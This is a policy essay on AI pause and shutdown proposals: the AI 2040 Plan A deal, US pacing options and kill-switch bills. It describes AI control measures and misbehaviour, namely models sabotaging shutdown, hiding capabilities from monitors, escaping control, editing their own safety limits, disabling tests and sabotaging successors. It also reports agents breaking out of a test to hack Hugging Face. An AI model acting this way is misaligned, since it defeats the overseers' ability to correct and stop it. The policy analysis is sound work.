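The deal starts with hardware. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to the rest. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take only one or two years to get ready.

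In the scenario, China agrees partly because it shares America's fears and partly because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better for it than second place. That reasoning is sensible, but it also suggests that the United States has more to give up, and the scenario simply assumes that American reluctance won't be an obstacle.

#### Stopping and restarting

In the scenario, the two governments first put together a crude deal in a hurry. Training stops, but people can go on using existing models. The governments refit data centres so that they can only run inference, which fairly quickly gives each side good assurance that the other is complying. If nobody has developed the refitting technology in advance, the AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a while.

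Training resumes after long negotiations. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them, but in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The negotiated regime is built around *total research transparency*, under which companies must publish their AI research but not the weights of their frontier models. Each government can see what the other's companies are trying, object to it and perhaps agree on a ban. Companies also have less incentive to look for better algorithms, since they can't keep their discoveries to themselves. The two governments try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead, because chips are easier to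 monitor.

*Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main mechanism by which the regime decides what to regulate. But regulators who can see the research still have to decide what to do about it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in great detail how to make compute visible but has no decision procedures. This is a serious gap because the scheme depends on a ceiling that moves, and the AI Futures Project needs a rule for what happens when Washington wants to raise it and Beijing does not.

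#### The dates

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The new administration chooses Plan A |
| 2030 | The infrastructure is ready and the stop to training takes full effect |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under the shared ceiling |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | The two countries stop raising the ceiling when AIs match the most brilliant people |
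| 2040 | Governments give aligned AIs control over the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

The plan's main purpose is to reach the second stop, in the mid-2030s, when governments would put vast numbers of genius-level AIs to work on making later AIs safe. Since these AIs might not be trustworthy, they would stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. These precautions aren't expected to contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling would stay in place until researchers have solved alignment.

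In 2040 the AIs take over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. A president would still run the country, but an AI could, for instance, refuse to launch nuclear missiles for somebody attempting a coup. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon afterwards only to keep the story moving, and that people should give the aligned AIs until 2100 if they want that long to be sure.

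Even the slow version would be very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could hold off superintelligence for long with millions of AIs at the level of top experts already at work, and would expect it within a few years.

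The new data centres would let both countries race much faster if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could capture them. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is a soft target. This arrangement seems one of the least plausible parts of the plan, but the plan needs it, or something like it, to make a breakdown survivable.

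### Pacing American companies first

*AI 2040* puts the agreement with China before serious regulation at home. The AI Futures Project reversed that order a few weeks later in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote in under a week in response to the letter. The paper offers four options and suggests that the government start with the simplest, then choose either the second or the third, and work towards the fourth.

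#### A temporary pause

The government could order companies to stop improving their frontier models, including those used only internally. It could enforce this by requiring them to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies would keep their revenue but could not train anything. They might still generate data to train on later, and their human researchers could go on finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap while the government sets up rules that let training resume.

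#### A division of compute

Under the second option a company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves

$$100\% - 70\% - 25\% = 5\%$$

for making its models more capable. Take the 58-day training run on 100,000 H100s from earlier. A company that owned exactly that many chips could use 5,000 of them for the run, which would then take 1,160 days, or a little over three years. But a company with two million chips could put 100,000 on it and finish in 58 days as before. A percentage slows companies down only until they have bought enough hardware. The government would therefore have to keep measuring what the models can do and tighten the shares when progress was too fast.

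Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects are a mixture of both. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code, so a company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would be using it up on improvements that every competitor could also use. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them keep some details secret, because a company that had to reveal its best methods would have a reason to do its safety research on outdated models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would not matter much if companies wasted it, and raise it once the rules worked.

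Some capabilities research would still happen. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective total closer to 10%. The rules would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' records, to stop them from getting around the limits through their customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance.

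#### A limit on models used for research

The third option aims to slow the feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

The faster AI development is already moving, the more this rule would slow it. Suppose that each finished model helps to produce the next one in three months. Making it wait nine months first would stretch each generation to twelve months, cutting the pace to a quarter. If a generation took 18 months anyway, the wait would stretch it to 27, only half as long again. These figures exaggerate the effect, because people and older models would keep working during the wait, but they show why the rule suits forecasters who are unsure how fast AI will advance. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development should expect the rule to cause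 little disruption.

The rule would also mean that the public got to use new models before those models were used for AI research, which would give society some warning. It would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor or make it loyal to itself. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with practice. It will get harder as more of a company's ordinary software work passes through AI systems, and companies could argue over which work qualifies for the exceptions for testing and safety research.

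#### A ceiling on risk

The first three options limit speed as a stand-in for danger, while the fourth would limit danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a given period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and bar any company from exceeding a set level of risk.

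The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the stretch between two milestones. At the first, AI has fully automated coding. At the second, it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Suppose that the journey takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to 40% without letting China get ahead. With three companies, each running the same monthly risk $p$ independently of the others, there are $3 \times 18 = 54$ company-months, and

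$$1 - (1 - p)^{54} = 0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.60^{1/54} \approx 0.0094,$$

or roughly 1% per company per month. The same formula gives about 2.5% for the race at full speed.

The AI Futures Project admits that 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is around 14,000 times that rate, and the accident would be far worse. Yet the project thinks companies might find even 1% very hard to achieve. They would need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to their computers.

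There is also a problem with stating the ceiling as a monthly figure. The 18 months assume full speed, but the purpose of the regime is to go slower. If it added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and a steady 1% would give a total risk of

$$1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 60\%.$$

The monthly ceiling would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total risk at 40%. A company that takes twice as long at the same monthly risk does not make anyone safer, so the government would also need to limit the total risk.

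The fourth option is attractive because it leaves companies free to find the least burdensome way of being safe. They could agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to control, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or move ahead quickly when they had good evidence that it was safe. The compute shares reward none of these choices, and they provide most of their extra time early on, when models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time late, when the danger is greatest and capable AIs can help with the work.

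But the scheme depends on numbers that nobody yet knows how to produce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on information from several companies, but it contains no quantitative estimates. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use their judgement to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's probability would be much harder to prove than an official's lie about a compute share. The AI Futures Project concedes that a poor version of the scheme could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game.

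#### What about China?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have nothing new to copy. MIRI's estimate was six months. On either figure, domestic pacing would gain about a year at most, compared with years or decades under an international agreement.

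If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. But the lead would be most likely to run out late in the process, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most. The project's better argument is that American companies cannot currently protect their models from theft by a determined state, so racing ahead may just give China the results. A slower pace with much better security could even leave the United States further ahead.

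#### What to build now

Domestic pacing mainly lacks a group of trained people with a right of entry. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to vet auditors in advance, decide what they may see, and work out how AI could assist them. An AI auditor's memory can be wiped after an audit, which protects trade secrets. Companies could start reporting how they divide their compute, what safety incidents they have had, and whether they trained their models to look safer than they are.

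The project would also test each option before anyone needed it, starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%. It prefers running real trials to building the monitoring and leaving it unused, partly because the trials might do some good straight away. An international version would need equipment that could withstand a government's attempts to defeat it, such as network taps for data centres and technology to refit data centres so that they can run only inference. It would also need early measures to stop countries from accumulating undeclared chips.

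### Why not simply stop?

*AI 2040* also sketches alternatives to Plan A, including sabotaging China's AI projects and racing to superintelligence. The most serious alternative is *Plan S*, which would completely shut down frontier development for as long as possible. It resembles MIRI's draft agreement, and the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to it. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a critic under the project's announcement, said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A."

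They prefer continuing AI development to halting it mainly because treaties end. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown collapsed after ten years in which nobody had made AI safer, the race would resume from much the same place. The authors would rather work on making AI safer while an agreement holds.

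They are not confident in their own agreement either. Friedman reports that they see about a 48% chance of its collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is

$$1 - 0.52^{1/10} \approx 6.3\%$$

a year, and a shutdown facing the same odds would have only about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years. That is a strong argument against relying on a very long pause. But Plan A itself needs about ten years, from 2030 to 2040, so by its authors' own estimate it is close to a coin toss whether the deal holds until the handover. If it failed in 2037, the world would contain vast numbers of genius-level AIs and the data centres to run them. A failed shutdown would leave weaker models and fewer chips. Which plan is safer therefore depends heavily on how much useful safety research those AIs would have done by then.

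The second objection to a long pause is that someone could cheat. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, which would be 100,000 chips once the world has about 6.7 million, as it almost certainly will by 2030. That is enough to repeat a training run like GPT-6 Astra's. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. One commenter asked how that could be right, given that the leading companies in the group's own scenario of an unrestrained race were only about a year away when training stopped.

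The limit on a secret project has to be compute. With 1.5% of the chips, it would need 67 years to do as many calculations as all the chips do in one, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, a ten-year timeline for the project is believable. If progress depends mostly on ideas, the project could move much faster, and under total research transparency it could also read everyone else's ideas.

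The commenter who argued for a shutdown thinks that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to prevent this. He would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, make spreading it a crime, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress by making companies publish their discoveries, which gives them less reason to look for new ones. He answered that the field advanced through open publication. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

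His historical point is good and weakens the case for transparency as a way to slow AI down. But secrecy has problems too. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both sat in on the research, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then run it without the other noticing. The advocate of a shutdown conceded that this would still be very bad, but said he mainly wanted the delay. A Plan A co-author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

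Another proposal in the same discussion was to destroy the chip factories and much of the existing hardware. The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make cheating more rewarding. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage over rivals who have millions of chips and excellent AIs, but it could be decisive in a world that had given up both. One contributor to the project favours a middle course of letting research continue but severely restricting the supply of chips. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

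Both plans begin by locating the chips and stopping training, and they differ only on when to start again. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggests that the choice between them could wait. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects researchers who work on alignment with AI assistance to converge on wrong answers, when the honest conclusion would be to back off. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he thinks has a chance of succeeding. Governments would then have to give up extremely rapid growth, after years of benefiting from it, because of a warning from their researchers.

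## Who would build the off switch, and who could use it?

Plans that rely on nearly the same technology can put very different people in charge of it. For example, a register of the world's AI chips could serve an American official, a joint body of rival governments, or a general choosing targets.

The power to stop AI could rest in four places. Each company could keep a switch for its own systems. One government could order companies to stop. Several governments could share that power. Or each great power could prepare to sabotage any rival's AI project that went too far.

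Members of the US Congress introduced several relevant bills in 2026. Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to use the switch. The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also give the government power over development. The best-known case for relying on sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

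The table mentions who pays only where a plan makes that clear.

| Plan | Who builds it (and pays, if stated) | Who checks | Who may order a halt | Who could refuse or stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Developers | Whoever tests the models | Developers, acting together | Any developer that breaks its promise |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers | Left open in Kennedy's description | Each developer, for its own system | A developer that prefers not to act |
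| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers, at their own cost | Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, for one company's system | Developers below the thresholds; users of open-weight or foreign models |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Independent auditors | Secretary of Commerce, for one developer's model | Foreign developers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | The same department | Congress, by passing the Act | Foreign developers |
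| *How to pace the US frontier* | The US government and companies | Auditors with a privileged employee's access | The US government, for all American frontier companies | Foreign developers |
| ControlAI's regulator | National governments and licensed companies | The regulator | The regulator's board, for one model or application | Developers in countries without a regulator |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Governments and AI safety institutes | Public auditors and accredited firms | The auditors, for one model | Countries outside the treaty |
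| "Pause Button" paper | Chipmakers, cloud providers and governments | The authorities that register chips | The authority that licenses chips | Owners of old or altered chips |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The US government and chipmakers | The US government, later an international agency | The US government, later the countries that sign | Countries that reject the cap |
| PauseAI proposal | Countries and an international agency | The agency's inspectors | Countries, by treaty | Countries outside the treaty |
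| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the US and China | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The coalition, by signing; the technical body, for permitted runs | Countries outside, at the risk of sanctions or attack |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The US and China | Each other's inspectors | Both governments together | Either government, by leaving the deal |
| "Hardwired pause" | Chip factories and governments | Inspectors | Governments that include the US and China | A government that hides old chips |
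| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each great power's intelligence services and armed forces | Each power, by spying on the others | Any power able to sabotage the project | The target, by defending itself or retaliating |

### Companies keep the switch

Kennedy wants every company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. He would let the companies decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's on 24 September.

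Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives a good reason for this arrangement. Whoever uses a kill switch probably has to act quickly and be fairly sure that a shutdown is necessary, and he thinks both are harder for an official than for the company running the model.

But Vermeer also explains why a company might never use the switch. Turning off a data centre to stop a rogue agent also stops all the other work there, which angers customers and exposes the company to lawsuits. If the company isn't liable for the damage when it fails to act, it may be rational to keep everything running. A duty to install a switch therefore achieves little without some incentive to use it. Aguirre's strict liability would provide one, at least for harms small enough for a company to pay for.

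Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have already published commitments to stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Each company judges for itself whether it has reached that point, and one that stopped alone would lose business to competitors. GovAI's coordinated pausing scheme is meant to solve the second problem by having developers stop together.

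On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. He feared that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for a rule about "advanced" models, but legislators can address it by defining which systems the rule covers.

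### The government gives the order

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), developers would build and operate the switch, but they would have to use it when the Secretary of Homeland Security told them to. Anadolu points out that officials could not operate the switch themselves and would have no direct access to a developer's servers.

#### Which systems does it cover?

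A system falls under the bill if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Suppose that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, and at half the chip's top 8-bit speed that comes to

$$C = 4 \times 10^7 \times 3600 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

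This is about 14 times the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which ControlAI would require a licence. The threshold is also set in dollars, so it rises in FLOP as cloud prices fall and $100 million buys more compute. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it instead.

The developer must also offer the system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover a company that kept a powerful model for its own use. Read strictly, the revenue test could also exempt a newly released model, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could close such gaps. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that CISA would write the rules on which companies,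 models and incidents the law covers, and the bill requires the agency to revisit the definitions of companies and systems every year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect them, according to an article on his office's website. He called them a difficult problem, because a company cannot fix copies it has already released.

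#### What could the Secretary order?

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less compute, disabling a single capability, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu describes several of these as duties, but the bill lets CISA decide whether to require them. It would be a pity if CISA left out the backups, because a hospital or power company could tolerate a return to last year's model much better than a sudden loss of service. Officials with that option would probably also be less afraid to act.

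The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill counts any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
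- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are high, but the definition of lost control requires no minimum harm. A coding agent that disabled a test to make its program appear to work could arguably qualify. The developer's protection is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident, and the Secretary decides what is proportionate.

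Under the bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary could act only after an incident, not on a prediction, although the sponsors describe shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm." Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the purpose is to stop something that is spreading.

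After receiving an order, the company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check that it had, inspecting the site if necessary. Because the company would keep the weights, it could restart the model later.

#### Appeals and fines

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company heard anything. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

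The fines are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for one day of defiance would exceed two weeks' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours. The Attorney General could also take a company to court, which may be the more serious threat to the largest developers.

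#### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the breach, because it began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being a test once the agents attacked an outside company. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define the "other structured testing" that it also exempts.

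Critics

 have described the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to this one incident, a concern that Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) takes up. That seems unfair, since the draft on Lieu's website carries the date 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The date may also explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection. He told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law as soon as something went wrong. He also expects companies to treat the legal standard as a target and stop competing on safety once they have met it.

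Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate shows how little some people understand the technology. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Gates said AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. But if he is right, companies can still switch their systems off, and a law requiring them to keep this ability would be a small burden on them. Monitoring would make the law more useful, because officials cannot order a shutdown of something they haven't noticed.

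### Why is one company's kill switch not a halt?

Vermeer says the meaning of a kill switch depends on its scale. Stopping an AI system in a single building could be trivially easy, by cutting the power or the internet connection, but stopping one worldwide might mean shutting down the internet.

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be close to the small end of that scale. It would stop one company's system while every other developer kept training and selling models. Customers could switch to a competitor the same day, and a rogue agent could switch too. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, a small program that gives the model tasks and a memory. If a company cut off its model, the harness could send the same task to another company's model, including a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only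 shutting down the whole internet would be sure to work. That is probably too pessimistic, since investigators can sometimes find the computers running a malicious program, but a kill switch at the model's developer would not help them find those computers.

An off switch would also not undo what an agent had already done. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly says an agent that has been shut down may leave behind the security flaws it found, the tools it wrote to exploit them and a foothold in somebody's network. The same critic warns that criminals could steal the switch, forge an order to use it or hold it for ransom.

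Copies outside the developer's control are the hardest case. RAND has studied loss-of-control emergencies, and Vermeer has examined what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The options include disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. All of them are unreliable, and the first two would cause enormous collateral damage. A kill switch is therefore best used before a system has copied itself, when the evidence that it is dangerous is likely to be weakest.

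Even a successful shutdown could disrupt businesses. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that they could lose important workflows overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Many businesses are also unprepared to stop their own AI agents. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

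A halt has the opposite limitation. Most of the halts in these plans permit inference, so governments could stop every large training run in the world and still leave a dangerous model running. They would need both the power to halt training and the power to shut down a model, and would probably use them at different times. Officials might need to shut down a rogue system within minutes, while a halt on training could take weeks to negotiate and would then have to last for years.

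### American powers over a whole industry

One proposal from the 2023 debate about pausing AI came close to halt readiness for a single country. The US government would build *visibility* into AI development and *brakes* to stop it. A new regulator would track large computing clusters and license the most advanced systems. In an emergency, the regulator could order one developer to stop and, if the risk was great enough, begin a moratorium on developing, deploying and spreading dangerous AI. The president, and eventually Congress, would have to confirm the moratorium. The proposal did not call for an immediate pause, on the grounds that a pause would help only if governments used it to set up lasting controls.

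This arrangement addresses several complaints about the kill-switch bills. The regulator could act across the whole industry before anyone got hurt, and it would already know where the chips were. Requiring several people to agree would also make the power harder to abuse, although a president who disliked regulation could let the moratorium lapse.

No bill in Congress has quite this design, but the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, shares part of it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could apply to an unreleased model of the kind involved in the Hugging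 Face attack. Each order would apply to only one developer, so to halt frontier AI nationally, the Secretary would have to make the finding for every frontier company.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt the whole American industry without a separate order from anyone. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold as $10^{25}$ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Sanders' office says that people who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty."

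Congress would start the pause, but whoever staffed the department would decide when the pause ended. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, or Congress refused to fund it, the pause could last for years without a vote to extend it. A president who wanted to resume development quickly could fill the posts and have the department write weak rules.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January. If it didn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The two versions of the superintelligence ban were also in committee.

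In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led talks on the chamber's own bipartisan AI safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in late September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks had reached a standstill.

The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes a vote on some form of emergency power more likely. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so even if every Democrat agreed, it would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Moran now co-chairs a cross-party caucus on AI safety, so a few Republican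 votes seem likely, but 30 would be hard to get. Trahan, meanwhile, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

California is acting on its own, though slowly. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order creating an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option. Nearly two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required one (The Indian Express, 2026). The panel will only advise, so California still has to decide whether to require a switch. A state could also do little about models that companies train and run elsewhere.

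### Governments hold the power together

American law cannot stop a Chinese developer, so the plans for a worldwide halt give the power to several governments. *A Narrow Path* proposes an international commission to set the rules, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory for research that nobody else may do.

In most of the treaty plans, the important power is the veto. Either the US or China could block a medium-sized training run under MIRI's draft, or a higher ceiling on capability in *AI 2040*. If the two disagree, AI capability stays at its current level. This suits people who fear a hasty restart, but it also lets either government withhold approval to win a concession on trade.

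Renewable chip licences make the choice especially clear. Petrie suggests that several parties should have to cooperate to use the signing key. If $n$ governments hold shares of the key and $k$ of them must agree to issue a licence, the number that have to refuse in order to stop the chips is

$$h = n - k + 1.$$

Licensed chips would keep running only if at least $k$ of five governments approved. With $k = 3$, three refusals would halt them. With $k = 5$, any one government could switch off every licensed chip in the world. With $k = 1$, any one government could keep the chips running against the wishes of the other four.

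A switch controlled only by the United States and China could follow one of two rules. If both must sign for AI hardware to keep running, either can halt both countries, but if one signature is enough, neither can stop the other. Requiring both signatures would also be lopsided in practice, since by Fithian's account OpenAI has more AI hardware than all of China, and Americans would lose far more from a shutdown. Adding other governments would allow a compromise, but each superpower would worry about whose side those governments were on.

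Building the switch requires cooperation from countries that might not share control of it. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany supply essential machines, chips, memory and optics, so any of them could delay a plan that depends on new hardware. They could reasonably ask for a say in how others used the switch.

### Each power can stop its rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that great powers already have a crude way of stopping one another. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, a rival could spy on the project, disrupt its training with cyberattacks and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. This threat should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the standoff safer, for example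 by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

This arrangement is the easiest of the four to start because it needs no treaty, inspectors, new chips or mutual trust. Governments would mainly invest in espionage and cyber weapons, as they already do.

It is much less clear that such attacks could produce a halt. A cyberattack can ruin a training run, but the developer can repair the damage and start again. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere or what the researchers have learned. To hold a rival back for ten years, a state might have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time. It would also have to judge from secret intelligence whether a large cluster was training a superintelligence or serving customers. Its threat to attack would be useless if it waited too long, but striking too early could start a war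 over a cluster that was only running existing models.

Both MIRI's draft and *AI 2040* keep some threat of force, but as part of an agreement. Under either plan, a government under suspicion could let inspectors see what its chips were doing. In a standoff, it could only deny the accusation, and its rival would have good reason not to believe it.

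## What would turn readiness into a halt?

The plans differ on what should trigger a halt. Some call for one when a model shows a dangerous ability in a test or a training run exceeds a compute limit. Others call for a halt after an incident, rely on experts to assess the risk, or leave the decision to political leaders without setting any condition in advance.

### Comparing the triggers

Few of the plans give a response time, so the times in the table are rough estimates. A plan that combines several triggers appears under its main one.

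| Trigger | Plans | Who measures | How fast the response must come | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | *Coordinated Pausing*; ControlAI's regulator; the ceiling in *AI 2040*; *23 low-regret recommendations* | Developers, auditors or regulators | Days, before the developer relies on the model or a thief copies it | Partly, since somebody has to interpret the test |
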